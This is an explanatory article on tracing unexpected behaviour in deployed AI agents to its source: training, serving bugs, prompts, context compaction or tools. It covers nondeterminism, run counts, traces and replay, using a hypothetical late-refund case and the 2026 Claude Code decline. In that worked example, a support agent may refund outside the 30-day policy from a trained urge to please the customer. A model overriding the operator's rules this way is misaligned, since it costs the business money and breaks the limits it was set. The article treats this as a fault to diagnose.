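# Diagnosing unexpected behaviour in deployed AI agents, and the limits of fixing it by editing prompts

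## The parts of an agent product and the places where unexpected behaviour can start

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, look up an order, run a command on a computer or send an email. The model runs inside a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and limits what those calls may do. Customers see the model and harness as a single product, such as a support assistant or a coding assistant, and when it does something strange they report that "the AI" did it. The person fixing the problem must first find out which part caused it.

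That person often works for a company that built the harness and pays another company for access to the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that ran agents in production or in pilots. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, which customers reach over a network while the maker keeps the weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds). Fourteen did no training of their own and steered an off-the-shelf model through the text it receives. The researchers found many participants through their professional networks and warn against reading the figures as prevalence estimates, so the figures show that this arrangement is common but not how common it is across the industry.

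### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents work in much the same way. A turn begins when the user types a request. The harness then builds the model's input from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions; a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts; notes on what the agent may do without asking; a description of the folder it is working in; and, at the end, the user's message. Each message has a role that sets its priority, with "system" at the top, then "developer", "user" and "assistant". The model's context is everything it receives as input at one step.

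The builder of the harness writes only part of this. On OpenAI's service, the server sets the order of the opening items and supplies the text of the top-priority system message, while the harness supplies the tools and the instructions.

The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness, not the model, executes the call. The harness then adds the call and its result to the end of the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which writes again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

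Codex includes the full context in every request, so the server does not have to store earlier requests. At step 40, therefore, the model has only as much of step 3 as the harness has kept in that context. The harness cannot keep everything, because every model has a maximum input length. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a process called compaction. Part of that list is encrypted, so the developer cannot read everything that was kept. Bolin also notes that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools that users add from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

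### Where a cause can lie

Unexpected behaviour can start at any point in this loop, or earlier, during the model's training. In the table, "builder" means the company that makes the agent product, and "provider" means the company that trains and runs the model. One company can be both.

| Place | What can go wrong | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards or examples teach the model an unwanted habit | Provider; everyone else sees only the behaviour | Provider; the builder in part, where the provider sells further training |
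| Model version and settings | A new version or default changes how much the model reasons or how it treats old instructions | Builder and provider | Builder, within the options on offer |
| Serving system | Faulty servers or compilers distort the output | Provider | Provider |
| System prompt | Instructions are missing, vague or contradictory | Builder | Builder |
| Tool descriptions and results | A description misleads, or a result is wrong or ambiguous | Builder and the tool's supplier | Whoever maintains the tool |
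| Context handling | The harness drops, shortens or garbles something the model needs | Builder, apart from encrypted items | Builder |
| Permissions | A tool accepts an action that the company's policy forbids | Builder and the tool's supplier | Builder and the tool's supplier |
| User interface | The screen hides a setting or a warning | Builder and user | Builder |
| User's request | The request omits a fact or asks for the wrong thing | User, and the builder if it keeps records | User |

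Training a model for one setting can produce a habit that also appears in others. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal designed to encourage that personality tended to score answers with these creatures above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in samples that did not use the personality. An outside company building on the model could have counted the mentions of goblins but could not have inspected the reward signal.

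Builders can do even less about the serving system. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed worse answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three separate bugs in its serving system. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler, could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. A customer who rewrote prompts in response would have been changing the wrong part of the system and would have had no direct way to find out.

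Builders can adjust some settings, but the provider decides which ones. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 describes five levels of "effort", which govern how much the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off only at the lower three. The service rejects any attempt to change temperature, an older setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Defaults also change between versions. A request with no reasoning setting ran without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but runs with it on Claude Opus 5, so changing only the model's name can change the agent's behaviour. Old instructions can also have new effects. Anthropic advises developers to delete lines that told earlier models to check their work, because Claude Opus 5 does this unprompted and checks too much when a prompt also asks for it.

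The builder also does not see everything the model writes. Claude Opus 5 returns its reasoning as an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI offers summaries of its models' reasoning but withholds the raw text, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

Several causes can be active together, and then they are much harder to tell apart. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, found three changes behind the complaints:

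- On 4 March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the screen appear frozen. It later added notices and a selector to the interface, but most users stayed on the default.
- On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
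- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of the agent's messages. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance with that line in place.

Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, uneven decline. All three were in the product around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, which had not changed, noticed no decline.

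Such flaws are common elsewhere too. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 57,780 development records, such as bug reports and code changes, from 30 open-source agent projects. It divided the harness into seven layers and found flaws in every layer. Of the 30 projects, 29 had flaws in the control loop, the tools and the logging. A language model did much of the sorting, with human checks, so the counts may not be exact. Logging flaws make the other flaws harder to find, because the developer lacks a proper record of what happened.

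### One late refund, five possible causes

Suppose an online shop refunds orders only within 30 days of delivery. On 20 April, a customer asks the shop's support agent to refund a kettle that arrived on 4 March, 47 days earlier. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool, and the customer gets the money. At least five faults could cause this refund.

The 30-day rule may have been missing from the context. For example, the agent might have opened a help article containing the rule early in a long conversation, and compaction might later have replaced the article with a summary that left out the time limit. To check, the developer can look for the rule in the exact input the model received at the step where it called the refund tool.

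If the rule is there, the agent may be misreading the date. When a lookup tool returns "03/04/2026", it could mean that the kettle arrived on 4 March or 3 April, and on the second reading only 17 days have passed. A reply that mentions 3 April would point to this cause, as would refunds that stop when the tool returns "4 March 2026" instead. A subtler clue is that the mistake can only affect orders that arrived in the first twelve days of a month, because no number above 12 can be read as a month.

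Conflicting instructions would produce a different pattern. The system prompt might contain the 30-day rule in one paragraph and, much further down, an instruction to settle every complaint about a faulty product in the first conversation. The rule would then be in the context and the date would be clear, but customers with broken kettles would get late refunds while those who changed their minds would not. Deleting the second instruction in a test copy of the agent should stop the late refunds.

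A cause in training is harder to establish. A model whose training favoured pleasing the customer might write that 47 days have passed and then refund the kettle anyway, as a gesture of goodwill. The developer can rule out other causes by checking that the rule is present, the date is clear, and nothing in the prompt supports an exception. They can also keep the facts fixed and vary how upset the customer sounds, or give the identical context to another maker's model. If refunds rise with the customer's distress, or the other model refuses the refund, the model is more likely to be the cause. This is still weaker evidence than a missing sentence or a garbled date, because the developer cannot inspect the training.

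Finally, the refund tool may pay out on any valid order number without checking anything else. This would explain why the refund went through but not why the model called the tool, so it can be true alongside any of the other causes. It is also the easiest cause to confirm, because the developer can call the tool by hand with an expired order and see whether it pays out.

In an ordinary program, the shop's rule would be a line of code comparing the number of days since delivery with 30, and a programmer could trace the wrong refund back to that line. An agent may have no such line. Chen and colleagues point out that its behaviour takes shape while it runs, from the model's response to prompts, retrieved text and tools, and that a failure usually does not correspond to one place in the source code or the prompt. Some agent failures are still ordinary programming errors, such as a refund tool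 without a check or the bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning. That bug was in specific lines of code, but it passed code review and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

### The prompt patch and its appeal

Many developers would respond to the kettle case by adding "Never refund an order more than 30 days after delivery" to the system prompt. This is a prompt patch, which is an instruction or example that a developer adds or changes in a prompt to stop one observed failure.

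Developers have good reasons to try editing the prompt first. The edit takes minutes and adds little more than a few words of input to each request. If it does harm, the developer can delete the line. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights, which most builders lack. Some providers sell fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on its own examples, but this option isn't always available. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve version to organisations that had not used it before. According to the company's email, which a customer posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

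Teams that could train a model often choose not to. Those Pan and colleagues interviewed said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. They preferred methods they could read, control and revise quickly. In the accompanying survey, 79% of deployed agents had prompts that people wrote by hand, some with help from a language model, and only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically.

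Habit and convenience only partly explain the preference for added text. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an automated optimiser improve agents that ran on small, cheap models across seven business tasks. The optimiser could also rewrite tools and add checks to the control loop, but 86% of the successful adaptations added material to the context, while 43% created new tools. The researchers attribute this to the range of problems text can address, because it can supply missing knowledge, spell out a plan, explain a tool or repeat a neglected rule. They also warn that a longer context causes failures of its own.

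Companies with full access to the weights use prompt patches too. OpenAI had already begun to train GPT-5.5 when it understood where the goblins came from. It removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against them to the Codex developer prompt. It also published a short command that starts Codex without that instruction.

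## Confirming that the behaviour is real and reproducing it

The developer at the online shop reads the complaint about the kettle, types the same request into a test copy of the agent and gets a refusal. The refusal is hard to interpret because the agent may grant a late refund in one conversation out of fifty, or may grant one every time under conditions that the test did not recreate. If the developer stops there, they will dismiss a valid complaint. Had they added a line to the prompt before running the test, they would have credited that line with a refusal that the old prompt also produced.

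### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Anthropic typically limits the choice to a group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, which keeps out nonsense but still lets the output vary considerably. The same input can therefore produce a refusal one day and a refund the next, even though nobody has changed anything. These differences build up in an agent because the model reads its own earlier output. Changing one word in a search can bring back a different help article, which changes the context for every later step.

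The same input often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

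The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and for speed, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the text differs from that point on.

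The same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects, for this case, many engineers' explanation that the differences come from processor cores running in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab also tested its own explanation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a speed test on a smaller model. Only whoever runs the servers can make this change, so it doesn't help the many teams that rent a closed model.

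*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers, as the batch size does. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning. Most agent developers therefore can't count on repeating a run exactly, so they have to measure how often a failure happens.

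### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs, and each run is independent of the others. A developer who tries the task 20 times then has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of seeing no failures.

If an agent fails on 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs enough runs to bring 0.95ⁿ down to 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the developer needs 59 runs. For rare failures, a good rule of thumb for the number of runs is three divided by the failure rate.

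| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, an agent that passes 20 tests in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Customers also run the agent far more often than its developer does. If it handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails in 1% of them, about 100 customers a day will see a failure that the developer would probably miss in 20 tries.

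Chance can also make a stable product look as if it has got worse. At a steady failure rate of 5%, a user who gives the agent 20 tasks should expect one failure, but about 7.5% of such users will have three or more. Out of 1,000 users, that is 75 people with a bad week and a good reason to complain, although the product is the same as before. Complaints of this kind are a regular feature of the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied making significant changes. To tell the two situations apart, a developer needs a failure rate from before the complaints began, measured on the same kind of task. (Comparing two rates takes more runs than spotting a single failure.)

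This arithmetic applies only if the test can trigger the failure. If the agent grants late refunds only after compaction has removed the 30-day rule, short test conversations will all pass, whether you run 59 or 5,900.

### What a fresh test leaves out

A developer can't always see all of a customer's session history, partly because some of it passes through the harness in encrypted form. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* examines the blocks of reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic return to the harness, which sends them back with later requests. Each block contains a random-looking string that gets longer when the model reasons more, and the provider's service returns an error if anyone alters the string. A developer who copies only the visible messages into a new session leaves these blocks out, so the model starts without the earlier reasoning it had when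 it failed.

Part of the work may also have run on a different model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect. Users could see this only in detailed logs.

The people who investigate a complaint often use a different product from the customer's. Staff at a software company tend to use the next version, with unfinished features switched on, and their accounts may be part of internal experiments. They can use the agent all day without encountering a customer's problem, as happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

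### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic made the first of the three changes behind Claude Code's decline deliberately, lowering the default effort from high to medium on 4 March. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it told users about the change in a dialog box. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

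Anthropic's engineers made the change of 26 March to save money for users who returned to an old session. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed input so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again at each request, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after an hour must therefore pay for the full conversation anyway, so the engineers decided to shorten it by removing old reasoning once, at that point. Because of a bug, every later request in the session also removed all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was partway through a series of tool calls, this removed even the reasoning from the current turn.

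The agent could still see its edits and commands but not its reasons for them, so it became forgetful and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. It would have been hard to guess from the complaints alone that the two problems had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

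The last change was a prompt edit. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than the model before it, so Anthropic began adjusting the harness a few weeks before release. One new line in the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The company doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and it says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the line was a sensible precaution, but the 3% is only a rough estimate of its effect.

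Put on a calendar, the three changes look like this:

| Dates in 2026 | What was in force | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort and the clearing bug | The same users, and anyone on those models who resumed a session after an idle hour |
| 7 to 10 April | The clearing bug | Users on those models who resumed a session after an idle hour |
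| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | Nobody on an up-to-date version |
| 16 to 20 April | The length limits | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Only the effort change and the clearing bug overlapped in time. The length limits arrived six days after the bug fix, so users could mistake the new problem for the old one. Two people could complain about "worse" answers on the same day for different reasons, while a third, who had set the effort to high and started a new session each morning, saw no decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual mix of feedback. At first, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems.

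Two unrelated experiments made the clearing bug harder to find. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the customer version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, which should help in general but would not have been enough here.

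Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug partly because it involved Claude Code's handling of context, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who looked at only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic later gave the same code change to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when running on Opus 4.6. The bug was also missed because triggering it required leaving a session idle for over an hour and then continuing for several turns, which few tests do.

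Some customers normally worked this way, although Anthropic describes the situation as a corner case. Simon Willison, an independent developer who commented on Anthropic's account, counted 11 sessions on his computer that he had left open for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. If Anthropic had tested the way users like him work, it would have been much more likely to find the bug.

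The company lost goodwill because of the delay. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

### One user's audit of 6,852 sessions

Some users had collected their own evidence. In early April, a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page attracted wide attention. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the account to Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director in the headline. InfoQ also credits her with the audit behind the complaint. However, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, describes the data as his own and says Claude produced the analysis from it.

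The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects, between 30 January and 1 April. Its most useful figures are counts of what the agent did. The agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited up to 12 February, and 2.0 after 8 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Anyone with session logs can compute such figures, and they are much better evidence than a general impression that the agent has become lazy.

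Other figures in the audit are weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik had added each phrase after an incident in which the agent used it, so the script would naturally find more matches in the bad weeks. He also ran more sessions at once, going from between one and three in February to ten or more across many projects in March, while requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The audit attributes part of this increase to the agent's mistakes. Still, someone supervising ten sessions will interrupt them differently from someone supervising two, and new projects may need more or less reading. The early baseline is also unsteady. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and only 6.3 a week later.

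Anthropic's account supports the audit's general claim that something in the product had changed. InfoQ goes further, saying the reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but the dates fit less well. In the audit, the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The clearing bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the length limits came after the logs end. In a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, the audit's author said he had been using maximum effort. If he did so throughout March, the new default can't explain his results for that month either.

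Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, offered another explanation for February. On 9 February Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how much to reason on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. Cherny thought this could have contributed to the drop in reasoning that the audit estimated. He rejected the audit's main claim, that the decline was caused by a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, and said that change affected only the display. The audit's numbers partly support him, since most of the estimated decline came before the reasoning began to disappear from the logs.

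Cherny's explanation gained some support when another user sent in records of five bad sessions, all run at high effort. Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where the agent made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off as a stopgap. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the records still got poor results. Anthropic's later account does not mention adaptive thinking, so it remains unclear whether it was a fourth cause.

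The audit also claimed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to the load on its servers. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The logs are not enough to determine whether the claim is true, because the estimates vary widely from hour to hour, and the estimate for one of the most striking hours is based on only 13 blocks of reasoning. An outsider's records can show that an agent's behaviour changed and roughly when, but they are much less reliable as evidence of what the provider did to cause it.

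### When the fault is in the servers

The three server bugs of August and September 2025 were harder still for customers to identify, because their copy of the product had not changed. The routing bug, which sent requests to the wrong kind of server, began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share to its 16% peak two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

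This routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. The arithmetic above assumes independent runs, and these were not. One user could reproduce the problem repeatedly while a colleague with the same prompt saw nothing, and both reports would be accurate. The problem also varied with the service used to reach the model. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for the same models, the misdirected share never exceeded 0.18%. The bug that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers did not affect other companies' services.

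The compiler bug shows how an earlier fix can hide a deeper fault. To choose the next token quickly, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem, not knowing that it also hid this one. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the bug. Its effects depended on which calculations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. When a change is easy to reverse and there is good reason to suspect it, a developer can reverse it without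 waiting for a perfect reproduction.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless users had sent them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's server change, which looked like routine maintenance.

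### The order of checks

These cases suggest starting with dates. The developer should find the earliest bad run and the last good one, then list everything that changed in between, including maintenance that seems irrelevant. Dates can rule out some causes with little effort. For example, a complaint about Claude Code from 10 March can't be due to a bug that Anthropic introduced on 26 March. The developer should also check the provider's status page, although it may lag well behind events. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the server incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, 38 days after the routing bug began.

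The tester should next match the customer's versions of the harness, model, prompt and tools before trying to reproduce the complaint. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases by number and date and gives a command that shows which one a user has installed, so the tester can install the same one. It also helps to keep a copy of the exact input the model received, since an announcement is not proof of what a product contains. InfoQ repeats a Reddit user's claim that the length limits stayed in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and a copy of the input from that day would show whether they were still there.

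The developer should then look at who has the problem and who doesn't. Affected users may share a model, a subscription plan or a habit, such as returning to old sessions. The developer can quickly separate a fault in the harness from one in the model or the servers by sending the same request through two routes, such as through the product and directly to the provider's API.

The next step is to match the users' settings, especially the ones they never change. Most Claude Code users, for example, kept the default effort level, so a tester who switched to high effort long ago will be testing a different configuration from theirs.

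The developer should change the prompt last. If someone has edited it recently, the edit will already have turned up in the check of dates and versions, and undoing it is the obvious test. Adding a new instruction can change the agent's behaviour whatever the original cause was, so it can remove the symptom without fixing the fault, as Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 did. In the kettle case, the developer should first run the customer's actual conversation at least 59 times, with its shortened history, the same versions and settings, and the prompt unchanged. If the agent refuses the refund every time, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails to do so in fewer than 5% of such runs.

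## Recording a run and finding the step where it went wrong

Suppose one of the developer's 59 test conversations does end in a late refund. How much the developer can learn from the failed run depends on what the harness saved. If it saved only the customer's messages and the word "refunded", the developer can confirm the failure but not explain it. To explain it, they need a trace, which is a record of every model call, tool call and result in order.

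### What a trace should contain

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four parts of each step in a trace: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action that takes place, and what the environment returns. The proposed action and the actual one can differ, for example when the harness blocks a call or sends it twice.

These items describe what the agent did. To explain it or repeat it, the developer also needs to know the conditions at the time.

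| What to save | What it would settle in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| The full input to each model call, exactly as the harness sent it | Whether the 30-day rule was still in the context when the agent called the refund tool |
| Model version and settings, such as effort | Whether the customer's agent and the test copy ran on the same model in the same way |
| Versions of the system prompt and tool descriptions | Whether the prompt that day told the agent to settle every complaint in the first conversation |
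| Raw arguments and raw results of each tool call | Whether the lookup tool returned "03/04/2026" or "4 March 2026" |
| The state of outside systems before and after each change | Whether a colleague had already approved an exception, and whether the money left the account |
| The time of each step | Which date the agent was counting from |

Tool results need to be recorded raw because many log viewers reformat them. If the viewer shows every date in one format, the developer will read "4 March 2026" where the model received "03/04/2026", and have no reason to suspect the date.

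*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how much a fuller record helps. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, each labelled with the step where it went wrong. Automated methods picked the labelled step in 30.3% of runs when they had the complete trace. That was 76% better than with the agents' outputs alone, which implies a baseline of about 17%. Access to a running copy of the system improved step accuracy by a further 10%. Most diagnoses were wrong even with everything available, but the gain from complete traces only required the agent's developers to save more of each run, without any change to the diagnostic method.

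Saving everything can make a log long and repetitive. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Because the harness sends the whole context again at every step, a simple log also stores the same text many times. If each of 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the last input holds 80,000 tokens and the 40 inputs together hold 1.64 million. A harness can avoid this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages went into each call, in order. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, now defines common names for model calls and agent steps, which helps developers compare many traces or move them between tools.

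### What is often missing

The trace from a closed model usually contains at most a summary of the model's reasoning. The developer can see that the agent treated the kettle as delivered on 3 April, but not whether it considered and rejected 4 March.

Text that the harness removed before the call is easier to overlook, because the trace can appear complete without it. Many harnesses log events as they happen, so the log still shows the help article with the 30-day rule even if compaction later removed the rule from the context. A developer who reads only that log will conclude that the agent ignored the rule, and may add a line to the prompt telling it to pay more attention.

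### Replaying a run

A developer with a good trace can test an explanation by replay, which means restarting the run from a chosen step, with or without a change. The harness loads the saved context up to that step, sends it to the same model version with the same settings, and lets the agent continue. The developer can send encrypted reasoning back but cannot edit it.

The outside world is harder to restore than the context, because emails have gone out and stock levels and web pages have changed since the original run. In that run, the refund tool also paid the customer. A replay that starts before the refund calls the tool again when the payment is already on record. The tool may then return "already refunded", which the agent never saw the first time, or, if it is badly designed, pay the customer again.

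Developers have a few ways around this, but each has limits. The harness can answer repeated tool calls with the saved results, but this fails when the agent makes a call that is not in the trace, which a useful correction will often cause. The developer can restore a copy of the database from before the chosen step, but the shop has no copy of its bank's or courier's systems. A simulated tool can generate plausible results, but its mistakes then become part of the test. Huo and colleagues say that developers still lack practical tools for controlling outside dependencies and replaying failures reliably enough to use them as regression tests.

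Replay is much easier in a closed test environment. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated retail customers, scores each run by the final state of a database. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses this setup to find failed steps without calling a model. The method goes through the agent's changes to the database and looks for the earliest one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the required final state. A real shop has no list of correct actions, and many of the things its agent changes are outside the shop's database.

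### The decisive error

Most research on this problem tries to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. This definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs published in May 2025.

Let τ = (s₁, …, s_T) be a run of T steps, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For any step t, keep everything before t as it happened, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the agent continue from there. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive error is at step

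t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

In a system with several agents, whichever agent acted at step t* is the responsible one.

The kettle case shows why the definition specifies the earliest step. The date is 20 April, the kettle arrived on 4 March, and the run succeeds if the agent declines the refund and explains why.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Would a correct action here have saved the run? |
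|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer's orders | Order 7731, one kettle | Already correct |
| 2 | Looks up the delivery | "Delivered 03/04/2026" | Already correct |
| 3 | Notes that the kettle arrived on 3 April | | Yes |
| 4 | Searches the help pages for the time limit | "30 days from delivery" | Already correct |
| 5 | Counts 17 days and concludes that the order qualifies | | Yes |
| 6 | Asks why the customer is returning the kettle | "I don't need it" | Already correct |
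| 7 | Checks how the customer paid | By card | Already correct |
| 8 | Calls the refund tool | "Paid" | Yes |
| 9 | Tells the customer that the money is on its way | | No, the money has gone |

The shop would notice step 8, where the agent pays out the money. Correcting either step 5 or step 8 would have saved the run, but the decisive error is at step 3. The later steps would be reasonable if the kettle had arrived on 3 April, the wrong date the agent was using, and the subtraction at step 5 is correct for that date.

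The steps that follow a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps trying to recover and going astray again. Anyone who looks for the most obvious error in that trace will pick a step well after step 12.

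The definition depends on someone's judgement of what the correct action was. An annotator might argue that the agent should have noticed the ambiguous date and checked the courier's tracking page at step 2, which would move the decisive error one step earlier. The definition also identifies which step went wrong but not what to change. The lookup tool's date format led to the agent's mistake at step 3, so the shop may do better to fix the tool than to instruct the agent.

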